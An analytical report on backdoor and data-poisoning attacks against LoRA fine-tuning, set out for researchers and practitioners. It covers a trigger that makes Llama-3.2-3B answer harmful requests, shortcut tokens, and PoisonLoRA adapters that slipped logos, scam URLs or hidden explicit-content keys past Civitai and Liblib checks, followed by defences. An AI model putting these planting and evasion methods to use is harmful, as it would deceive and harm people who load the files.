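LoRA's advantage was also small in a model that writes text. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on instructions, 2% of them poisoned so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. Three backdoors succeeded 90.91%, 92.93% and 86.87% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 84.85%, 88.89% and 84.85% with LoRA. These percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, which would make the gaps six, four and two prompts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor an adapter, so LoRA does not prevent backdoors even where it resists them better than full fine-tuning.

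### Rank, starting variance and learning rate

Liang and colleagues varied LoRA's rank from 4 to 512. On clean data, the rank made little difference. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy dropped sharply below a certain rank, about 16 on SST-2. With 0.15% of the samples backdoored, higher ranks made the model more vulnerable. To protect against backdoors, they therefore recommend the lowest rank that still performs well, although a low rank makes wrong labels more harmful.

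The starting variance of A mattered less and, contrary to the theory, had almost no effect on the damage from wrong labels. A smaller variance did help under a backdoor. With one initialization method, accuracy on SST-2-style tests was 91.26% at about the usual variance and 88.48% at six times that, but the spread at the higher variance was 6.42 points. Larger starting values in A also increase the gradient on B, so the variance may act partly as a second learning rate.

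The learning rate complicates the comparison. Low-rank LoRA runs used 3 × 10⁻⁵, while full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA used a tenth of that. The choice is reasonable because LoRA generally needs a higher rate to learn at the same speed, but similar accuracy on clean data does not mean that two methods have learned a rare feature equally well. In a run of 10,000 steps with 8 samples per batch, the model sees a sample 80,000 times, and at a poisoning rate of 0.15% only about 120 of those samples are poisoned. A model could learn its main task from the rest and still be partway through learning the trigger. Some of LoRA's resistance may therefore come from learning the trigger more slowly, in which case longer training would reduce it.

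### One token in every review

Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class and left all the labels correct. This fault could easily arise by accident, because text copied from the web often contains such items. If only the positive reviews contain a date, a model can learn to predict "positive" from the date instead of from the review's content.

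The experiments used adapters of ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 on models with 22 million to 8 billion weights. One of the four data sets was IMDB, which has 25,000 film reviews for training. The researchers altered 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the texts in the chosen class, adding either one token per text or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of the text's length.

A rank-64 adapter was trained on data with one date in every review of one class. When all 25,000 test reviews contained a date, the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When the dates had been in the other class, it assigned 24,488 to that one. A model trained on clean reviews split the same test reviews 14,003 to 10,997. One token per review was therefore enough to determine almost all of the model's predictions, but this was the largest adapter in the study, and the token was in about half of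 the training set.

Paraphrasing the texts with another language model reduced the success of such manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8% in one test. It removed HTML tags well, but dates and names often remained because they can look like part of the text.

### Whether leaner adapters are more vulnerable

According to the abstract of *LoRA Users Beware* (ICLR 2026), the more resource-efficient the LoRA setup, the more vulnerable the model is to aggressive attacks. When the added tokens equalled 10% of each altered text, higher ranks generally reduced the model's reliance on them. With a single token per text, the effect usually reversed, and a higher rank made the model rely on the token more. In one 335-million-weight model, the score for reliance on a single country name rose from 0.67 at rank 1 to 3.00 at rank 64, although for dates it fell from 4.21 to 3.62.

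*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis based on the same work, suggests an explanation but does not claim to prove it. The token shifts the model's internal representation in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can capture, whereas the real task needs several directions. With few tokens, the shortcut accounts for most of the fit, and extra rank only strengthens it. With many tokens, the shortcut no longer explains all of the training data, so the model uses the extra rank for the real task.

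The score is the difference in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) between a test set with the tokens and a clean one. The tokens appear only in their own class, so they help a model that relies on them. If half of the texts in one of two classes have tokens, the score cannot exceed 25 points, and a model that already classifies clean reviews well can gain little from them. A low score may therefore mean that the model has learned the task rather than that it ignores the tokens.

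Results at different training lengths support this reading. After 500 steps, the smallest model scored 20.14 at rank 1 and 6.97 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the scores were 5.27 and 4.34, so the gap had shrunk from 13.17 to 0.93. Much of the apparent weakness of a low-rank adapter may be that it learns the real task more slowly.

Full fine-tuning was not consistently safer. These are the scores on IMDB, where higher means more reliance on the token:

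| Model | Weights | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

Both of the larger models relied on the token more after full fine-tuning than after LoRA at any rank. The LoRA columns show results for heavy injection into half of the texts in one class. Mateos Salles and colleagues do not specify the amount of injection for the full fine-tuning runs, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives little support to the idea that LoRA creates the vulnerability.

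### How far the two papers disagree

| | Liang and colleagues | Mateos Salles and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered samples | trigger with a changed label, or a wrong label alone | extra tokens with a correct label |
| Share of the training set | 0.1–0.45% with triggers, 5–35% with wrong labels | about 12.5–50% on IMDB |
| LoRA ranks | 4–512 | 1–64 |
| Full fine-tuning | in all the main comparisons | one set of runs on IMDB |

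The papers mostly test different things. The smallest share of altered reviews on IMDB was almost 28 times the largest share of triggered samples in the main backdoor tests. A model that resists a trigger that appears in one of 500 samples could easily learn a token that appears in one of four. Mateos Salles also stresses that the token experiments are not a backdoor attack.

The experiments are fairly consistent where they overlap. In both papers, a higher rank tends to make a faint signal more dangerous and heavy corruption less so. The results are only loosely comparable, because "faint" means few samples in one paper and few tokens per sample in the other. In Liang and colleagues' work, the closest match to the token experiments is the backdoor on correctly labelled samples, where LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by only 0.6 points.

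Settling this question would require training the same model on the same altered texts with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using LoRA ranks from 1 to several hundred and altering 0.1% to 50% of the texts. Each method would need its own tuned learning rate and several training lengths, so that slow learning isn't mistaken for robustness. Every test input should contain the token, whatever its class, because that measures the takeover directly.

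### Five photographs instead of thousands of texts

The main experiments in both papers are on text classification, and the smallest training set in *LoRA Users Beware* has about 4,550 texts. Neither the papers nor the thesis compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a few images, some of them bad, as in the dog owner's case.

In the thesis's test on pictures, Mateos Salles fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on CIFAR-10 after adding patches, borders or checkerboard patterns to some of the pictures, and found evidence that CLIP was robust to them. The proposed reason is that CLIP's training compares each picture with a caption that does not mention the added pattern, and penalises the model for drifting away from the caption. DreamBooth has no such penalty, so the result probably does not apply to it.

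The closest evidence for image generators comes from Le and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on four perturbed portraits. Likeness fell about as much with LoRA as with full DreamBooth. Because all four portraits were perturbed, the test doesn't measure whether LoRA increases or reduces the influence of one bad picture among good ones.

There is some reason to expect only a small difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning here. In Liang and colleagues' account, a low rank matters because many samples have to share a few directions. Thousands of texts have to share them in an adapter of rank 8, but such an adapter has more directions than the owner has photographs. Liang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a rank above √N is enough to keep LoRA training on N samples out of bad local minima. That means a rank of 159 for 25,000 reviews but only 3 for five photographs. Counting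 each photograph as one sample is crude, since a diffusion model processes it in many parts and at many noise levels. If the count is roughly right, LoRA at ordinary ranks could learn the watermark about as well as full fine-tuning does. Somebody could check this by running the watermark test on five photographs with both methods and stopping each run at the same likeness to the dog.

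## Reuse of unvetted data and adapters in practice

A dog owner who fine-tunes a model on five of their own photographs can look through them all in a minute. Other people train on pictures that strangers made or collected, or skip the training and load an adapter that a stranger made.

### How bad samples reach a small set

Matsumoto thinks outsiders can rarely poison a fine-tuning set. He considers the risk greatest when companies train on pictures that users submit, when teams reuse data sets without vetting them, and when distortions accumulate over a series of fine-tuning jobs.

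Jang and colleagues assumed in their logo attack that the user would reuse an existing data set. The size of the set matters because a user can look through 78 tarot cards in a few minutes but is unlikely to look through 3,000 Midjourney pictures.

If a company trains a separate adapter for each customer, a bad picture affects only the customer who uploaded it, but if the company pools the uploads, every customer gets the flaw.

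People also scrape pictures from the web. Some artists treat their work with Nightshade or Glaze before they publish it, so someone who trains a style adapter on one artist's gallery could end up with a set in which every picture is perturbed. Some large collections consist of web addresses instead of picture files, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what those addresses return. Poisoning such a collection costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A small style set published as a list of links would have the same weakness.

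Some training sets consist of pictures generated by someone else's adapter. Chen and colleagues built their training sets partly this way. Any flaw in the original adapter can pass into the new set and then into the next model, as the logo did in Jang and colleagues' tests.

A flaw lasts longer when a new fine-tuning job starts from the weights of an earlier one. Shan and colleagues' poisoned model still drew the wrong concept most of the time after further training on clean pictures. A user who fine-tunes someone else's fine-tuned model can therefore inherit a flaw that inspecting the new pictures would not reveal.

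### Poisoned data sets and malicious adapters

When an attacker poisons a data set, the victim still does the training, so the attacker doesn't control the base model, the learning rate or the number of steps. The clean pictures in the set may also counteract the bad ones, and the victim can inspect every picture.

The attacker trains a malicious adapter themselves, can repeat the training until the result is right, and publishes only the finished file, so the victim has no training pictures to inspect. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes an attacker who uses a small set of ordinary pictures to preserve the adapter's advertised function and adds a few others to plant the backdoor. A common adjective combined with the adapter's own harmless trigger word activates the backdoor, so a user could set it off by chance.

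Chen and colleagues compared the two routes in a side experiment. They trained adapters in the standard way on 50 pictures, 10 of which were poisoned. In the three scenarios for which they report this test, these adapters produced the unwanted content in 0 to about 1% of generated pictures, compared with 87 to 95% for adapters made with their own attack, PoisonLoRA.

Standard training on the poisoned set failed to teach the model the unwanted content even though a fifth of the samples were bad, which is evidence against the idea that any small set is fragile. By contrast, in Jang and colleagues' tests, a logo in a quarter of the tarot cards appeared in 14% of the output. Some of the difference may come from the type of content, because a legible web address or a violent scene is probably harder to learn than a simple logo. Chen and colleagues also had no particular reason to look for settings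 in which standard training worked, because it was the baseline for PoisonLoRA to beat.

### PoisonLoRA on Civitai and Liblib

Chen and colleagues' paper, due to appear at the CCS security conference in November 2026, is the closest thing to field evidence on malicious adapters. Chen and colleagues imagine an attacker with a consumer graphics card and public information, who takes a popular adapter, adds a hidden function and uploads the result, perhaps as a free version of a paid adapter. The attacker does not know which base model a user will choose, which other adapters the user will merge with it, or how the platform's checks work. Users pick adapters by their preview pictures, descriptions and download counts.

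The study covers two kinds of hidden function. In concept hijacking, an ordinary word in a user's prompt makes a brand's logo or the address of a scam website appear in the picture. In task injection, a secret key lets the attacker generate sexual or violent pictures with an adapter that looks harmless to everyone else. When Chen and colleagues ran all four scenarios on their own machines, 85 to 100% of the pictures contained the intended content.

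Civitai and Liblib, a similar Chinese platform, reportedly use automated scanners and human reviewers to check an adapter's preview pictures. They also compare files to catch reposts of other people's work. Neither platform checks the weights for malicious functions. Because a hijacked adapter produces normal previews and is a new file, it can pass both checks.

The researchers uploaded poisoned adapters to both sites, and none of the checks flagged them. They then used the sites' online generators to make 100 pictures per setting. They tested only the logo and the web address, since the platforms forbid sexual and violent material. The table gives the range of success rates in per cent when the prompt contained both the hijacked word and the adapter's trigger word. The last column shows how much more often the logo appeared with a poisoned adapter than with a clean one when the prompt contained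 neither word.

| What varied | Platform | Logo | Web address | Logo without the hijacked word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | Civitai | 96–100 | 85–100 | 4–9 |
| Base model | Civitai | 94–100 | 94–100 | 0–7 |
| Base model | Liblib | 83–100 | 87–93 | 5–18 |
| Sampler | Civitai | 100 | 100 | 8–24 |
| Sampler | Liblib | 100 | 77–100 | 12–27 |
| Number of merges (2 to 5) | Civitai | 100 | 100 | 0–14 |

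The abstract's claim of approximately 100% success on both platforms is accurate for most of the Civitai tests but overstated for Liblib. The paper's introduction also claims that the attack almost never activates by accident. This is true of the web address, which never appeared without the hijacked word, but not of the logo. With some samplers (the procedures that remove the noise step by step), the logo appeared in about a quarter of ordinary pictures.

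Users merge adapters, combining the weights of several into one, to mix styles. The abstract says that the attack survived more than five merges, but the reported results stop at five. The poisoned part probably stayed at full strength during these merges. If each merge had averaged two adapters equally, five merges would have left it at 1/32 of its strength, and a success rate of 100% would be hard to explain. When Chen and colleagues loaded the logo adapters at half strength in separate tests, the success rate fell to between 32 and 54%.

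In a direct test, merging a poisoned adapter with a clean one at one and a half times its weight weakened the attack. The web address then appeared in 29% of pictures when the prompt contained only the hijacked word, and in 73% when it also contained both adapters' trigger words.

The researchers kept all the poisoned uploads private and deleted them after the tests, so no other user could load them. Chen and colleagues do not claim that a poisoned adapter would survive the later rescans and user complaints that a public upload would face. As a rough test of whether strangers would download such a file, they published harmless variants of popular adapters, which gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The study shows that a malicious adapter could get past the checks at upload, but not that any are in circulation.

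The researchers reported their findings twice to the safety teams of both platforms before publication. Both acknowledged the reports, but neither gave a detailed plan to fix the problem.

### How many adapters people train

To show how much is at stake, Chen and colleagues write that Civitai trained 868,069 adapters per month. They cite a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out graphics processors and advertises "868K+ LoRAs trained per month". The number comes from an unnamed Civitai engineer, whom Runpod quotes there and in an undated blog post: "Last month alone, we trained 868,069 unique LoRAs on your platform."

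The figure is therefore a count for one unspecified month, which the case study presented as a monthly rate. It comes from a customer's remark in a supplier's marketing material, and nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked it. The order of magnitude may well be right, since the blog says Civitai makes three preview pictures for each adapter, which fits the 2.6 million pictures a month it also reports.

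The number is a count of adapters trained rather than published, so many could be failed attempts or private experiments that no stranger ever loads. Downloads are a better measure of exposure to malicious files. Among the seven adapters in Chen and colleagues' study, one that imitates oil painting had been downloaded 1.1 million times.

### Scanning adapter files

A platform could also scan an adapter's weights. Chen and colleagues tried PEFTGuard, an existing detector that learns to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones using only their weights. They trained it on 200 of each and tested it on 100 adapters, half of them poisoned. Its accuracy ranged from 50 to 84%, depending on which weights it examined and whether the test adapters had the same hidden target as those in training.

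The paper concludes that the detector, PEFTGuard, struggles. It caught every poisoned adapter except when it used only one particular group of weights, where it did no better than chance. Its other errors were all false alarms. At 84% accuracy, it flagged 16 of the 50 clean adapters, and at 78%, its best result on unfamiliar targets, it flagged 22. A site that received 868,069 clean adapters in a month would wrongly flag about 278,000 of them at a false alarm rate of 32%. The detector could still be useful to a single user choosing between a few adapters that do the same job.

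The researchers also tried to find the hidden trigger by searching for prompts on which the adapter produced unusually uniform pictures that differed from the base model's. After 200 rounds and more than 24 hours on a data-centre graphics card, the search had found neither of the two triggers they tested. But one of the best prompts it found, "recovery, beating, statistics", produced pictures with stray text, including a fragment that looked like a web address. They report no such search on a clean adapter, so we can't tell how often a harmless one would look equally suspicious.

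### The likelihood of deliberate poisoning

Matsumoto rates the impact of poisoned fine-tuning data as high but its likelihood as low to medium, and so the overall risk as low. This is because developers or business customers usually start the fine-tuning themselves, inside their own systems, with pictures they have selected, so outsiders have few ways to interfere (a narrow attack surface). Chen and colleagues, by contrast, observe that users constantly exchange, merge and republish adapters, with little more than download counts to judge them by.

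These views can be reconciled because they concern different people and different attacks. An attacker would struggle to tamper with the data of a company that trains on photographs of its own products. A hobbyist who downloads a style set lacks that protection, which is one of the exceptions Matsumoto makes. Chen and colleagues' evidence is about adapters, not data sets. An attacker who can publish an adapter has little reason to poison a data set and hope that somebody trains on it for long enough, because the attacker can test the adapter first and it works on everyone who loads it. Open sharing therefore probably adds more to the risk from malicious adapters than to the risk from poisoned data.

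A data set that gives attackers few openings can still contain accidental flaws. For example, people who select pictures for a style may not check for small logos or wrong captions.

Neither side gives a count of real attacks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes some cases in its entries on language models. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* lists thirteen scenarios and identifies several as real. In one of these, PoisonGPT, somebody changed a language model's weights directly, without using poisoned training data, and published the model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The scenarios also include a malicious LoRA adapter and a poisoned public data set, but the entry doesn't say that either has happened. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* refers to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from its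 users in 2016.

None of the cases that OWASP presents as real involves a poisoned fine-tuning set of a few to a few hundred samples. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because OWASP's examples are meant to illustrate the risks, not to count every attack. Few people would report a fault in a hobbyist's set of 20 pictures, and no one may ever notice a backdoor that works as intended.

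### Official guidance on reused data

The NSA guidance is for organisations, including government agencies and defence contractors, and much of it assumes large data sets and professional staff. It asks those who reuse other people's data to:

- verify as far as possible, before taking the data in, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material
- compare each file's hash with the one the curator published, and discard files that don't match
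- record where the data came from and every later change, with digital signatures
- look for duplicates and near-duplicates
- filter the data again before every fine-tuning run
- consider requiring the supplier to certify that the data contains no known compromised material

According to the guidance, an organisation that lacks the resources for such checks should not use data crawled from the web until some system for establishing trust exists. The guidance also calls for assurances about the training data of models that others have trained.

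OWASP recommends tracking the origins of data and changes to it with version control, vetting data suppliers and watching the training loss for anomalies. It also warns that backdoors are hard to test for. For models and adapters, it recommends using verifiable sources, signatures and file hashes, and it warns that the documentation published with a model doesn't guarantee where the model came from.

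The NSA suggests that adding clean data makes training more robust if the bad samples are few, and proposes outnumbering them with slightly altered copies of existing samples. This needs care in a small set. Copying the whole set multiplies the bad samples too, so their share stays the same. Copying only the clean samples requires knowing which those are, and then it is simpler to delete the bad ones. More clean data also helps only if it addresses the flaw. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding up to 99,000 samples did little against a trigger that none of them contained.

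The advice to find anomalies statistically has a similar problem. A bad picture in a set of five may not stand out from the normal variation among the good ones, as the experiments with wrong labels showed. But people with small sets can do checks that nobody could do on millions of pictures.

### Looking at every picture and caption

Checking 20 pictures and their captions takes ten minutes at half a minute each. That is enough time to find the wrong dog, an obvious watermark, a caption that names the wrong thing, or two nearly identical photographs. Viewing the pictures together on one screen, as well as one at a time, helps reveal faults that only show across the set, such as the same sofa behind the dog in every photograph.

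People inspecting images by eye can miss well-hidden changes, as participants in Jang and colleagues' study did with most of the logos. The NSA guidance also warns that edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model. Detecting faint perturbations requires software. LightShed caught almost all of the images that Nightshade had altered, but a detector built for one tool may miss images altered by another.

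A user who downloads an adapter can see only the preview pictures and the ones they generate with it. In blind comparisons by Chen and colleagues, people preferred the poisoned adapter's picture to the clean adapter's between 40 and 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Overall picture quality is therefore almost no help in spotting a poisoned adapter.

### Recording sources and file hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image file changes the code completely. If the maker of a data set publishes the hash of each image, users can confirm that their downloaded copies match the maker's. Users who keep the hashes can also confirm that nobody has altered the images between training runs.

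A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since its maker calculated the hash, so a picture that already had the watermark will pass. A different hash can be harmless, since saving the same photograph in another format also changes it. Hashes find exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, for which the NSA guidance suggests methods that measure similarity. Comparing files to catch reposts failed to stop PoisonLoRA because an adapter with altered weights has a new hash, as does every legitimate remix.

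The record of sources is probably more useful to the owner of a small set than the hashes. The owner has to find the first bad picture some other way, but the record then shows which others came from the same website, person or adapter, and those are worth checking again.

### Comparing outputs on unrelated prompts

A user can also compare what the base model and the fine-tuned model produce from the same prompts and starting noise. Prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning subject, such as "a backpack on a hill", reveal flaws that have spread beyond it. The comparison also shows which oddities were already in the base model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the base model alone drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of its pictures for prompts with "sportswear".

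The number of test pictures limits what this check can find. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of the output, the chance of seeing it at least once in n pictures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the user needs this many:

| Pictures with the flaw | Test pictures needed |
| --- | --- |
| 14% | 20 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The first row corresponds to the logo from Jang and colleagues' tarot set with a quarter of the cards poisoned, so a viewer who could recognize a logo would probably have noticed it in 20 pictures. PoisonLoRA's logo would have appeared in a sample of that size with a probability of 81% to over 99%, depending on the sampler used on Civitai. The sample would not have revealed the web address, which never appeared without its trigger.

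Unrelated prompts also won't reveal a flaw that training has tied to the subject's name. If the watermark appears only in pictures of "[V] dog", the user has to test that phrase too, in several settings.

It makes sense to test a stranger's adapter by combining its trigger word with many common words, since both concept hijacking and the attack in *When LoRA Betrays* depend on ordinary vocabulary. Chen and colleagues' search generated up to 80,000 pictures in a little over a day, or about one a second. At that speed, generating four pictures for each of 1,000 common words would take a little over an hour. If the list included "sportswear", a backdoor that works nearly every time would be hard to miss, provided that a person or program checked all 4,000 pictures. The time is a rough estimate for a data-centre card. The check has not been tested as a defence, and it would not find a secret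 key made of arbitrary characters.

### Retraining with one picture left out

The most direct way to measure a picture's influence is to train again without it. For 20 pictures, this takes 21 runs, one without each picture and one on the full set, or 210 minutes at 10 minutes per run. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter in 293 seconds. At that speed, all 21 runs would take about 102 minutes. Influence functions estimate a picture's influence without retraining, but they are least accurate for very small sets.

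Each run should use the same number of steps and the same test prompts. If a flaw disappears only when one picture is missing, that picture is probably the source. Some differences will be due to chance, because leaving out a picture also changes the order in which training uses the others. Changing only the random seed made a large difference in Pallakonda and colleagues' runs. Repeating the full run with five different seeds would take 50 minutes and show how much the results vary by chance.

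Leaving out pictures is an inefficient way to find unknown flaws. Suppose one picture in 20 has a logo, and the logo appears half as often in the output as in the training set, as in Jang and colleagues' tests with larger shares. The logo would be in 2.5% of the output, so the user would need 119 pictures from each run to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The user would have to check about 2,500 pictures across all 21 runs, when looking at the 20 training pictures might have been enough. Leaving out pictures is more useful when the user has already noticed something wrong in the output and cannot find its source.

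The method works poorly when two pictures have the same flaw, because either one can teach it. The toy model of a feature that clean pictures don't affect shows how poorly. With 20 pictures, 4,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, the results are:

| Pictures with the flaw | How far the model learns it | After leaving one of them out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% |

A user who left out only one of the two pictures would see little change and might conclude that it was harmless. Testing every pair would take 190 runs, or almost 32 hours. The record of sources helps because the user can leave out all the pictures from one source at a time, which takes only one run per source.

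If the user is confident that only one picture is bad, halving the set is faster. Training on ten of the twenty pictures shows which half contains the bad one, and repeating this with smaller groups finds it in at most five runs. The bad picture's share of the group rises each time, which should make the flaw easier to see. However, the model may not learn the subject properly from a very small group, and the resulting faults can hide the flaw.

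This retraining won't reveal a backdoor if the test prompts lack its trigger. Removing any one picture also won't eliminate a flaw that all the pictures share. If a flaw stays the same in every run and also appears in the base model, the user can at least rule out the reference set as the cause.

With five photographs, the dog owner needs only five extra runs, or 50 minutes, to leave out each photograph in turn. Each run omits a fifth of the set, so the generated dog may change a little from one run to the next. But in Ruiz and colleagues' tests, a corgi and a backpack came out no better with five photographs than with four. An owner who suspects one photograph can therefore leave it out, train once more and keep the new model if it looks right.
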